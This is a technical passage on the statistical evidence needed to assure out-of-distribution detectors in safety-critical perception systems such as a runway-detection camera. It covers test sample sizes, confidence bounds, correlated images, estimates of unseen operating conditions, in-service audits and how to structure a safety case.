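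A more serious leak occurs when developers respond to a particular weakness. After seeing the results for frosted blur, they might add a fifth image statistic that reacts to it. This would improve the detector, but frosted blur could no longer show how the detector handles a fault the developers had not thought of, which is what the reviewer most wants to know.

Testers should therefore divide the list by type of shift. They might give the developers fog, dusk and lost focus, and keep frost, vehicles and changed markings for verification. Dividing the images at random would put every type in both sets. The two sets also need different runways, because filtered versions of one image share everything except the filter. The 33,180 corrupted images in the runway study show only 79 runways.

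Developers often help write the hazard analysis, so they will know many of the shifts on the list. The testers can still keep all the images secret, along with which types of shift they have reserved. Once the developers have seen the result for a reserved type and changed the detector in response, that type counts as development data, and the testers need a new one for the next verification. They should keep a few spare types for this, and log every test run with the names of everyone who saw the result.

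## How many test cases a detection claim needs

Once the testers have chosen the types of shift, they must decide how many images of each type to collect. Each image that the detector should reject is a test, and a miss is a test on which the detector raises no alarm. The number of tests needed depends on the miss rate the testers want to rule out, with what confidence, and how many misses they will accept. The formulas are short, but they assume that the tests are independent, and images of the same few runways don't meet that assumption.

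### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on all n of a set of independently chosen foggy images. If its true miss rate on such images is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out every value of p that makes the result less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

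The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a miss rate of at most 1%, the testers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 tests, so 299. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary software. To support a failure probability of at most one in a billion, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

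Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional tests than lowering the miss-rate limit. Kläs and colleagues asked for 99.99% confidence in their stop-sign example. At that level, a 1% limit on the miss rate takes 917 tests, about three times as many as at 95% confidence.

### When it misses some

If the detector misses k of the n images, the testers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

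Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. With k = 0, this is the previous formula. The table gives the number of independent tests needed at 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Three misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
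| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

Judging a result therefore requires the number of test cases as well as the observed rate. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the inspection company TÜV Austria audits machine-learned systems. In one example, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate. Being right on 94 of 100 samples is too weak as evidence (p = 0.117), but being right on 188 of 200, also 94%, passes at the 5% level (p = 0.032).

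Simpler formulas can be misleading at low miss rates. The standard normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when there are no misses, as if the detector were perfect. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software, rejects it as unsafe for this reason and uses Clopper–Pearson. The Wilson interval is better but can still be too optimistic. After 14 tests without a miss, its 95% upper bound is 16%, but a detector with that miss rate would pass 14 tests without a miss 8% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson to Wilson because its safety guarantee needs bounds that hold at the stated confidence for every sample size.

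A test plan should also give a good detector a fair chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it would complete 299 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. A plan that allows up to 12 misses in 1,950 tests would pass it about 80% of the time.

The testers must fix the plan before they start. Suppose they plan 299 tests with no misses allowed, see a miss, extend the test to 473 with one miss allowed, and after a second miss extend it to 628 with two allowed. Each plan is valid on its own, but using them in sequence gives a detector with a true miss rate of 1% three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that stay valid however often someone looks at the results, but they require a somewhat larger sample.

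### Claims about twenty shift types at once

Each type of shift needs its own claim, and each claim has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If a detector misses just over 1% of cases for each of 20 types of shift, and the testers run 299 independent tests on each type, the probability that at least one type passes by luck is about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the claims. With 20 types, each bound may have a 0.05/20 = 0.25% chance of being wrong, and the zero-miss formula gives ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99 = 596.1. The testers therefore need 597 tests per type, or 11,940 in total, instead of 5,980. The number per type grows slowly as types are added, reaching only 757 for 100 types. The correction also works when the results for different types are related, as they will be if the testers made all 20 types by filtering the same photographs. *Conservative Perception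 Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies the correction to a set of Clopper–Pearson intervals, one for each range of operating conditions.

The correction is unnecessary if the safety case makes only the single claim that every listed type meets the limit, and drops that claim when any type fails. The team can wrongly accept this claim only if it passes a type that is over the limit, which has a probability of at most 5%, so 299 tests per type are enough. But if the team keeps the types that passed and removes the others from the list, it is making separate claims again and needs the correction.

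Requiring zero misses is unrealistic for a long list. Even a detector with a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the required limit, will miss about six of the 5,980 images. If the testers instead run 773 tests per type, or 15,460 in total, and allow up to three misses per type, this detector has about an 85% chance of passing all 20 types.

### Why images are not independent tests

The runway test set of Dario and colleagues has 2,212 images of 79 runways. Suppose someone adds fog to every image and a detector rejects them all. (The real detectors missed many.) If every image counts as an independent test, the miss rate is at most 0.14% with 95% confidence. If only the runways count as independent, the limit is 3.7%, which is 27 times as high.

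The difference arises because images of one runway share its surface, markings and surroundings. A detector that handles fog over pale concrete badly will probably miss many images of a pale concrete runway. Once it has rejected the first few images of a runway, the rest of that runway's 28 images add little evidence about other runways.

To count by runway, the testers record a miss for a runway if the detector misses any image of it. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robots that navigate by camera, similarly states its guarantee by environment, and an environment counts as a failure if the robot ever mistakes an obstacle for free space there. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) also calculates its main results by recording, to avoid inflating the sample size with neighbouring frames.

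### Choosing the unit of independence

Two images usually belong to the same unit if testers who learned that the detector had missed one would expect it to miss the other. The testers should start with the largest group of images that share a possible cause of misses, and use a smaller unit only if they have evidence that misses within the group are unrelated.

| Shift | What the images may share | Unit to count |
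| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded fog | The same bank of fog | One airport on one day |
| Staged frost | The same pattern of frost | One application of frost |
| Vehicles on the runway | The same vehicle or the same runway | Vehicles or runways, whichever are fewer |
| Filtered images | The same runway | One runway |

What counts as one test case also depends on the claim. Suppose frost was applied 60 separate times, but only to two cameras. The test then has 60 cases for a claim about frost on those cameras, but only two for a claim about every camera in the fleet. Two cases without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is at most 78%.

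A large dataset can contain few independent test cases. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines detectors that find cars with a laser scanner. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, treats nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. When the paper splits its data by scene instead of by frame, 67 of the 150 recorded scenes are left for testing, and between 9 and 12 of these show rain. If a detector missed nothing in 12 rain scenes, that result would support a claim that its miss rate in rain is at most 22%.

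Testers can count units only if they have recorded which unit each image came from. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, a study of endoscope images, could not correct for having several images of one patient because nobody had recorded which patient each image came from. Testers should record the runway, flight, date and camera for every test image.

### Effective sample size

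Counting only runways is cautious, because a second image of a runway usually adds some information. The formula used earlier for calibration frames gives a value in between. With 28 images per runway and a correlation ρ between misses on the same runway, the effective sample size is

2,212 / (1 + 27ρ)

The divisor is called the design effect. These are the bounds for the hypothetical test without a miss:

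| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,212 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 598 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 243 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 79 | 3.7% |

Correlations can be high. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) examines a benchmark of 176 drone-flight sequences, made by rendering each of 22 flight programs eight times. For the drone's speed towards or away from the sensor, the correlation between renderings of the same program was 0.68, which gives the 176 sequences an effective sample size of 31. For relative acceleration, the correlation was 0.83 and the effective sample size was 26. Because the correlation depends on the quantity measured, the testers need the correlation for misses rather than for a more convenient quantity such as brightness.

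When the detector has missed some images, the testers can estimate the design effect from the results. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates*, written for American health surveys, divides the variance found between clusters of people by the variance expected if people were sampled independently. It then puts the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, with a small correction for the number of clusters. Suppose the detector misses 22 of the 2,212 images. If the misses fall on 22 different runways, the bound is 1.4%. If 11 fall on each of two runways, the effective sample size drops to about 200 and the bound rises to 3.1%.

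This method fails when there are no misses, because both variances are then zero. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell analysts to use the plain sample size in that case and send the result for review. For a safety claim, that is the most optimistic choice, and it would restore the bound of 0.14% when the testers know least about the correlation.

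A safer approach is to try a range of correlations and find the one at which the claim fails. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* does this for hospital records that might include the same patient twice. In the runway example, a claim of at most 1% fails once the correlation exceeds about 0.24. The testers could then use development results, where the detector did miss some images, to check whether the correlation is likely to be below that value. Without such evidence, they should count each runway, rather than each image, as one test case.

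### When the mix of shifts is unknown

Suppose independent tests of three types of shift give these results:

| Shift | Misses | Tests | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| Lost focus | 3 | 299 | 2.6% |
| Frost | 10 | 100 | 16% |
| All three pooled | 13 | 698 | 2.9% |

The pooled figure is valid only if the three shifts occur in the same proportions in service as in the test. In a cold winter, most of the abnormal images might show frost, and the miss rate could then be several times higher than 2.9%.

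If the developers can justify a mix, they can weight the results by it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) models how likely each class of situation is and re-weights the test results to match. With 80% fog, 15% lost focus and 5% frost, the weighted bound is about 2.5%, after a Bonferroni correction so that all three bounds hold simultaneously. Doubling the share of frost and reducing fog to match raises the bound to 3.3%. The paper's own confidence interval has zero width when there are no failures, so testers should use Clopper–Pearson for each type instead. They should also allow for error in the mix. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* assumes that the operational distribution is known exactly and leaves estimated distributions to later work.

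If nobody can justify a mix, the safe choice is to report the highest bound, here 16% for frost. An average of miss rates cannot exceed the largest one, so this bound holds for every mix of the three types. It needs no Bonferroni correction, because it can be too low only if the bound for the type with the highest true miss rate is too low.

The miss rate for the worst type can be far above the average, as it was for frosted blur in the runway study. The worst-type bound covers only the types on the list. The miss rate for a type outside the list could be as high as 100%, however many images of the listed types the testers add.

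### Fourteen tests for an 80% requirement

The car in the earlier example needed a detector that catches about 80% of inputs from outside its ODD. A detector that catches exactly 80% would pass 14 independent tests without a miss only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so 14 such passes are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. To give a detector that catches 95% a good chance of passing, the testers can run 30 tests and allow two misses.

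These few tests would be strong evidence if the testers could draw them at random from the outside inputs that the cars will meet. Each kind of input, even one that nobody had thought of, would then appear in the sample with its true probability, and the 80% would apply to the whole mix without anyone having to list the kinds or weight them.

Nobody can draw such a sample before deployment, because developers have representative data only from inside the ODD. The typical mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues find in audits include test sets that are too small and data that does not represent the intended conditions, such as images made with filters instead of collected under those conditions.

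A larger test set corrects only the first of these mistakes. If the detector caught all of 14,000 independent images of fog, the upper bound on its miss rate for fog would fall to 0.02%, but its miss rate for a frosted lens would be as uncertain as before.

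## Arguing coverage when the operating conditions are not known

Kläs and colleagues conclude that developers should keep a learned detector's detection rate out of any quantitative safety argument, because nobody can draw a random sample of inputs from outside the ODD before deployment. They treat such a detector as a one-class classifier, which learns the boundary of a class from examples of that class alone. Developers can measure its false-alarm rate on normal data and rank several detectors on the same abnormal images, but neither result gives the detection rate for the abnormal inputs that will occur in use. They still recommend including a detector as a "last line of defense" against problems the developers failed to consider.

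The objection holds however good the detector is. Even if a detector would catch 99.9% of abnormal inputs in service, its developers cannot show this beforehand. To answer the objection, they must either use information that normal data lacks or argue for a claim that doesn't need a detection rate.

### When normal data is enough in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether more normal data would eventually solve the problem. They call detection learnable if a single training method, given only normal examples, gets ever closer to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every pairing of normal and abnormal data in a given set. They proved that no method can do so when the set includes every possible pairing, although in ordinary classification a single method can work for every distribution.

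Detection fails when normal and abnormal inputs overlap. Suppose some taxiways look exactly like runways in evening light. The best detector accepts these images if taxiways rarely appear in the camera's view and rejects them if taxiways appear often. The normal training images don't show how often taxiways will appear, so no method can learn which detector is best.

Detection can also fail without any overlap. However many normal images the developers collect, any image they have not seen could be normal or abnormal without contradicting the data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that this remains true even if the method can keep drawing normal examples until its stopping rule is met. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the longer version of the original study, proves similar impossibility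 results for AUROC, so switching to a measure that needs no threshold does not help either.

Learning becomes possible if the developers can assume something about the abnormal inputs or the shape of the data. Garov and Chaudhuri's results, in plain terms, are:

| Assumption | Is enough normal data eventually sufficient? | Can developers fix the amount in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal and abnormal inputs never coincide | No | No |
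| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs span a limited range |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs span a limited range |
| They never coincide, and the normal region is convex (no holes or dents) | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the normal data has a density (no probability piles up on single points or thin surfaces) | Yes | No |

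If every abnormal input lies more than a distance τ from every normal one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It will never accept an abnormal input, and its false-alarm rate will fall as the training set grows. An amount of data fixed in advance can still be too large to collect. If developers divide each of four image statistics into ten ranges, they have 10,000 cells to fill with data. With 20 features, they have 10²⁰.

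Anyone who relies on this result in a safety case has to argue that the minimum distance exists, and normal data cannot show that it does. For the runway detector with four image statistics, it almost certainly doesn't exist, since moderate frosted blur left the rejection rate unchanged. Testers can look for counterexamples by measuring the distance from each shifted image on which the model fails to the nearest normal image. The smallest distance they find is an upper limit on τ. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable for images that clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style, but perhaps not for images close to normal ones, and they warn against expecting any algorithm to work everywhere. The theory therefore supports the objection as far as normal data alone is concerned.

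### Replacing the unknown with a checkable rule

Kläs and colleagues make an exception for checks whose effect developers can estimate, such as the GPS check in their stop-sign example, which testers can try outside Germany. If the check raises an alarm on all of 299 independently chosen routes there, testers can claim a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

The runway system can use similar rules. It can calculate the sun's height from the clock and the aircraft's position, read the reported visibility, and compare successive frames to see whether the camera has frozen. Each rule checks a number against a known limit instead of judging how an image looks.

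Developers can claim credit for a rule only under the conditions it names. If the rules cover a share c of all use outside the ODD, and catch a share e of the cases they cover, the developers can claim a detection rate of c × e. For the GPS check, this rate was 49.5%. Even a perfect receiver could not have raised it above 50%, because only half of the outside use happened abroad. The earlier example needed a detection rate of 80%, so rules that catch 99% of the cases they cover would have to cover at least 81% of outside use.

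The developers therefore depend heavily on their estimate of c, which comes from fleet data and expert opinion. Kläs and colleagues advise experts to be pessimistic, which means guessing high for the total share of use outside the ODD and low for the part the rules cover. The total share also grows as authorities redesign signs and streets change. Kläs and colleagues treat it as an increasing function of time, so a claim based on it should have an expiry date. Within those limits, this is the easiest detection rate to defend, but it applies only to named conditions.

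### Defining the application domain as a distribution

A list of permitted conditions does not specify how often each one occurs. The TÜV Austria audit catalogue that Schweighofer and colleagues describe therefore asks for a "Stochastic Application Domain Definition" in three parts. For the runway camera, they might be:

- **How the data arises:** daylight approaches by one airline's aircraft to 40 named airports.
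- **Technical requirements for each input:** the camera model, its mounting, exposure and resolution, and the details recorded with each image.
- **How to draw a sample:** pick a flight at random from the year's schedule, then a random moment of its final approach.

The sampling instructions turn the description into a probability distribution. Schweighofer and colleagues show why they matter, using a system that finds scratches on painted metal parts. Of these parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. If testers pick parts at random, the system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a system that is perfect on blue parts still needs 60% on red ones to reach the same score. Another company cannot interpret the 80% without knowing how the testers chose the parts.

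Sampling from the domain also removes the need to list every condition. If 3% of the approaches are to wet runways, about 3% of the sample will show them, whether or not anyone thought of wet runways. The developers can run the model and the detector together on this sample and calculate an upper limit on the rate of dangerous outputs that raise no alarm. That limit applies to the defined domain as a whole, including conditions nobody listed.

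The sample provides evidence only about conditions within the definition, so it contains none about what will happen if an aircraft meets fog that the weather check missed. Schweighofer and colleagues have also found definitions that did not match the intended use, such as a system trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant for all of Europe. People will also disagree about how a written definition applies to borderline cases, which Schweighofer and colleagues settle by asking how an "average informed user" would read it, a standard borrowed from law. The sampling instructions also assume access to the whole domain, which developers rarely have before release.

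### Recording a fleet before release

Cheng and colleagues' plan to introduce the sensors first as driver assistance offers a way to get that access and to collect inputs from outside the ODD. Everything the fleet records in a year with the same sensor configuration serves as the population for a statistical test. The inputs from outside the ODD are a natural sample, and testers can count how many the detector accepts. An airline could do the same by carrying the runway camera on scheduled flights in all weather while the pilots land without it.

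The number of drives to record depends on how often the cars leave the ODD. If 0.5% of drives leave it, it takes about 6,000 recorded drives to get 30 that do, enough to test an 80% detection rate with two misses allowed. A claim of 99% requires 299 such drives without a miss, or about 60,000 recorded drives. Testers also have to identify the drives that left the ODD, and they can't use the detector for this because they would never find the drives it missed. They need position logs, weather records or a human review of randomly chosen drives.

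Cheng and colleagues assume that the camera works correctly, so faults such as a cracked lens still need separate tests. The mix of conditions is a harder problem, because a person may set off in thick fog but an automated car restricted to clear weather would not. After release, many of the inputs that still fall outside the ODD will come from conditions that change during a trip, such as a bank of fog on a clear morning. Testers can partly correct for this difference by counting only the recorded drives that began inside the ODD and then left it, though this leaves them with fewer cases.

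With that correction, fleet recording can support an overall detection rate for a learned detector on natural inputs from outside the ODD. Kläs and colleagues thought nobody could justify such a rate. The rate from fleet recording applies to the roads, seasons and years that the fleet recorded.

### Estimating the share of conditions nobody has seen

Even a large fleet will not meet every condition, but its records can indicate how much is missing. Suppose an analyst labels each of 10,000 independent drives with one condition, such as "motorway, heavy rain, dusk", and 20 of the labels occur exactly once. The Good–Turing method, which came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, estimates the probability that the next drive will show a condition missing from the record:

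unseen share ≈ conditions seen once / number of drives = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%

To see why, suppose we remove each drive from the record in turn and check whether its condition appears in the other 9,999. The condition is missing for exactly 20 drives. So if we treated each drive in turn as the newest, 0.2% of them would have shown a new condition.

The estimate needs a margin before it can go into a safety case. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, proved that, whatever the distribution of conditions, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

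unseen share ≤ estimate + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For 10,000 drives and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.05 percentage points. The bound is therefore about 5.3%, about 26 times the estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 6.4 million drives.

The margin is this wide partly because it ignores how few new conditions appeared. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, proved a bound that uses this information. If k of the last m drives showed a condition that no earlier drive had shown, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

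unseen share ≤ 2k/m + 4(e − 2) ln(1/δ) / m

Suppose that 15 of the last 5,000 drives were new in this sense. The bound is then 0.60% + 0.17%, or about 0.8%.

A simpler method is to treat the first 5,000 drives as the record and the last 5,000 as a test of it. Suppose that five of the 15 new conditions occurred twice, so 20 of the last 5,000 drives showed conditions missing from the first 5,000. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the share of drives with conditions missing from the first half. The share with conditions missing from the full record cannot be larger, so the same bound applies.

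| Method | Evidence | Unseen share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good–Turing estimate | 20 conditions seen once in 10,000 drives | About 0.2%, with no stated confidence |
| Bubeck and colleagues' bound | The same | At most 5.3% |
| Maurer's bound | 15 new conditions in the last 5,000 drives | At most 0.8% |
| Split record | 20 of the last 5,000 drives in conditions missing from the first 5,000 | At most 0.6% |

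The analyst has to choose the method and the split before looking at the results, since picking the lowest of several bounds afterwards lowers the confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good–Turing estimate between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and shows that no method can get below 0.25/n. For 10,000 drives, the typical error in the worst case is therefore about 0.8 percentage points for Good–Turing and at least 0.5 for any method, both larger than the estimate itself. Errors this large occur only for unfavourable distributions, but the developers don't know whether theirs is one. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 as the sample grows.

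The definition of a condition can matter more than any of these margins, because the same drives can give very different estimates. If the analyst labels drives only as "dry", "wet" or "snowy", each label will occur many times and the estimate will be zero. If the labels also include the exact traffic, road surface and angle of the sun, nearly every drive will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%.

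*Blind-Spot Mass* demonstrates this with data from wearable motion sensors. It first sorts 1,533 recordings of two people into 14 activities. Adding sensor tilt gives 44 combinations, and also adding movement intensity gives 78. At each step, more of the data falls into combinations with few examples. In another set of 1,674 recordings, sorted into still finer categories, about 95% of the data falls into combinations with fewer than five examples. These figures come from observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula, so they exclude combinations that never occurred.

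Maurer's version estimates the probability that the next input will lie further than a distance r from every recorded one, so the analyst chooses r instead of a set of named categories. As r increases, the share of images that count as new falls from almost all to none. The choice of r is easier to defend if the developers have tested how far an input can move from the recorded data before the model starts to fail. Another difficulty is that a single drive may pass through rain, a tunnel and roadworks. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) handles samples that show several features at once, and gives a confidence interval that holds for every sample size.

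A bound on the unseen share supports a claim about how complete the data is, under a stated definition of conditions. It isn't a detection rate, because the detector may catch all of the unseen conditions or none. If the developers assume that the system fails without an alarm in every unseen condition, the 0.6% from the split record is three times the 0.2% total allowed in the stop-sign example. They would then have to collect more drives or show that some unseen conditions are harmless.

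Bubeck and colleagues used their bound to decide where to search next. They were looking for dangerous events in simulations of a power grid and could draw cases from several sources. At each step, they drew from the source with the highest upper bound on its undiscovered share. A flight-test team could choose its next airport the same way, counting only conditions in which the model fails as discoveries.

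### When the mix of conditions changes

All these estimates assume that future drives come from the same distribution as past ones. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) studied protection systems for nuclear reactors, which have to respond to several classes of incident. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust a test result when the proportions of those classes change. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a failure probability of one in a thousand.

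Suppose a system has passed every test, with nᵢ tests in class i, and that class i makes up a share pᵢ of its use. Then, with confidence 1 − α,

failure rate ≤ (largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The formula uses the largest ratio instead of a sum over the classes because a clean result limits the failure rates of all classes jointly. The higher the failure rate in one class, the lower the rates in the others must be for a clean result to remain plausible. In the worst case, all failures occur in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

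Their example has 3,000 tests without a failure:

| Class | Tests | Share of use during testing | Share of use afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With the original mix, the tests support a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. After the change, the formula gives a limit of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. The limit rises because a rare class with only six tests has become common, and six tests can rule out only very high failure rates. An older formula that Bishop and Povyakalo examined would have given 0.2%, about a twentieth of the exact figure.

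Extra tests can prevent this. If any class might gain up to ten percentage points, adding 300 tests to each class keeps the bound at 0.1%. That adds 1,500 tests to the original 3,000. If only class 3 gets 300 more tests, another class could grow instead, and the bound would be about 0.23%.

The same formula can reduce the testing needed for a long list of shifts. The worst-type bound in the previous section required 299 tests for each of 20 types because it allowed for a winter in which every abnormal image showed the same fault. If the developers can show that no type will ever make up more than a quarter of the abnormal inputs, 75 tests per type with no misses are enough to support a 1% bound on the average miss rate. This reduces the total from 5,980 tests to 1,500.

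Such a bound supports a claim about any future mix within stated limits, but only for listed classes. An untested class could produce a failure every time, so its whole share of use must be added to the bound. The developers could use the split record to put an upper bound on that share. If at most 0.6% of use is in unseen conditions and the bound for the rest is 0.1%, the total bound is 0.7%. Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the total holds with at least 90%. This still assumes that the unseen share stays the same.

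### Auditing unflagged inputs in service

Once the system is in use, the operator can measure the rate of dangerous outputs directly. A reviewer draws inputs at random from those that raised no alarm, works out the correct answer for each, and checks whether the system's output was safe. The formula for a test without a miss applies here too, and for a limit of 0.2% at 95% confidence it gives 1,497 independently drawn inputs. If the audit finds no unsafe output among them, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of the unflagged inputs in the period sampled led to unsafe outputs. As a share of all inputs, the rate can't be higher. At the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues required, the audit needs 4,601 inputs.

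The reviewer judges only whether the network located the runway correctly, so nobody has to decide whether an input was out of distribution. Boxing a taxiway on an ordinary approach counts as a failure, while correctly locating an unfamiliar desert runway counts as a success. The sample can include conditions that nobody listed, in the same proportion as they occurred among the unflagged inputs. The audit doesn't produce a detection rate, but the safety case doesn't need one, because the requirement limits dangerous outputs.

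Random selection also solves the problem of correlated frames, at least for the period the log covers, because each draw from the whole log is independent of the others.

A reviewer can overlook failures. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions behind this kind of test, which appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. One assumption is that there is an adequate way to detect every failure. For the runway camera, reviewers can compare the network's answer with the surveyed position of the runway and a precise record of the aircraft's position. Where reviewers have to rely on their own judgement, the operator can mix in known failures and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only 80%, a clean audit supports a limit of 0.25% instead of 0.2%.

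The audit should also allow for an occasional failure. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the limit, would pass an audit of 1,497 inputs with no failures allowed only 47% of the time. Reviewing about 2,370 inputs allows one failure. As with other tests, the operator has to fix the number of inputs in advance.

The drawback is that the evidence arrives after people have started to rely on the system. Developers can get some of it earlier by running the model and detector on fleet recordings and auditing the inputs the detector did not flag. That result applies only to the mix of conditions in the recordings, so the audit has to start again after release.

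An audit does not cover later changes in use, because IEC 61508 also assumes that tested and future inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose three of the 1,497 inputs showed wet runways, and wet runways later make up 5% of use. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula raises the limit on failures from 0.2% to 5.0% (an exact calculation gives 3.2%), even though every audited output was safe. If the airline adds an airport whose kind of runway the audit never sampled, the audit gives no limit on failures there.

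Operators can repeat the audit, but they will notice a change only after a delay. Spread over a year, 1,497 inputs come to about 29 a week. If a software update or a new airport raised the rate of unsafe outputs to 2%, the audit would need about five weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Hodge and colleagues also want the system to log any violation of its safety requirements that would invalidate the safety case. When a change is planned, such as a new airport or camera, the operator has time for a larger audit before relying on the old limit again.

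## Writing the argument in the safety case

The developers may have a clean audit, a bound on missed fog and a table of filled ODD cells. In the safety case, they have to say which claim each result supports and how the claims together show that the landing system is acceptably safe. They also have to decide how much that safety depends on the detector, since a system that relies heavily on it needs much stronger evidence about it.

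### Seven claims about the detector

For the runway camera, the main claim could be that the detector meets its safety requirement at release and for as long as the airline uses it. Seven narrower claims support this one. The table gives the evidence for each, an assumption behind that evidence, and the defeater a reviewer is most likely to raise.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Likeliest defeater |
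| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requirement follows from the hazards | Hazard analysis, and the calculation of limits on missed detections and false alarms | The estimated share of use outside the ODD is high enough | Alarms create a hazard nobody analysed, such as repeated go-arounds on low fuel |
| The training data suffices | Coverage counts, learning curves by airport, and a log of how the team collected the images | The listed parameters include those the detector responds to | The images lack a permitted condition, such as wet tarmac |
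| The threshold holds on normal data | Scores from separate approaches that the team kept out of training | Service brings the same mix of conditions as calibration | The mix changes in winter |
| The test set covers the listed shifts | Results for every shift and grade, with the number of independent cases | Artificial shifts affect the detector as real ones do | The detector reacts to traces of the image filter |
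| The testers were independent | Separate teams, access records and a log of every test run | Nobody passed on results informally | Developers changed the detector after seeing a verification result |
| The case states what the tests left out, and a bound or another safeguard deals with it | List of untested conditions, bound on the unseen share of use, and tests of the other safeguard | The other safeguard does not fail for the same reason | A condition is missing from every list |
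| The argument stays valid in service | Audits of unflagged inputs, alarm rates by airport, and change records | Reviewers recognise unsafe outputs | A software update alters the images and nobody repeats the tests |

The claim about untested conditions needs the most care. If the team has no images taken through a cracked lens, for example, it can add a lens inspection before every flight, compare the camera's position estimate with another instrument's, or count every approach flown with a cracked lens as an undetected failure in the system's total. The safety case should name one of these options for each condition on the list. For conditions that nobody listed, the team can offer only a bound on the share of use in which they occur and, later, the results of the audits.

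### How much credit to take for the detector

Developers can claim that a detector reduces risk by a stated amount, that it is an extra safeguard, or only that it helped them find gaps during development. Each claim requires different evidence.

A stated reduction puts the detection rate into the calculation for the whole system. This is warranted if testers can draw a representative sample of the failures that the detector has to catch, such as model errors inside the ODD. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, at most 0.2% of uses may end in a dangerous failure, 0.05% of use falls outside the ODD, and the detector catches at least 30% of failures inside it. If the sign reader fails on 0.2% of inputs inside the ODD, the total failure rate is 0.25% without the detector and at most 0.19% with it. The system meets its target only because of the detector, so the developers must justify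 the 30% figure. If the sign reader fails on 0.1% of inputs, the total is 0.15% even without the detector, so the safety case doesn't need to count it. Developers can quickly check whether a safety case relies on the detector by removing it from the calculation.

A detector without a defensible detection rate can still be an extra safeguard. *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, divides the argument into two branches. One shows that the component meets its numerical target, and the other shows that safety measures in each phase of the component's life have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. An uncredited detector fits in the second branch. The developers still have to report its results on the listed shifts and show that its false alarms do no serious harm.

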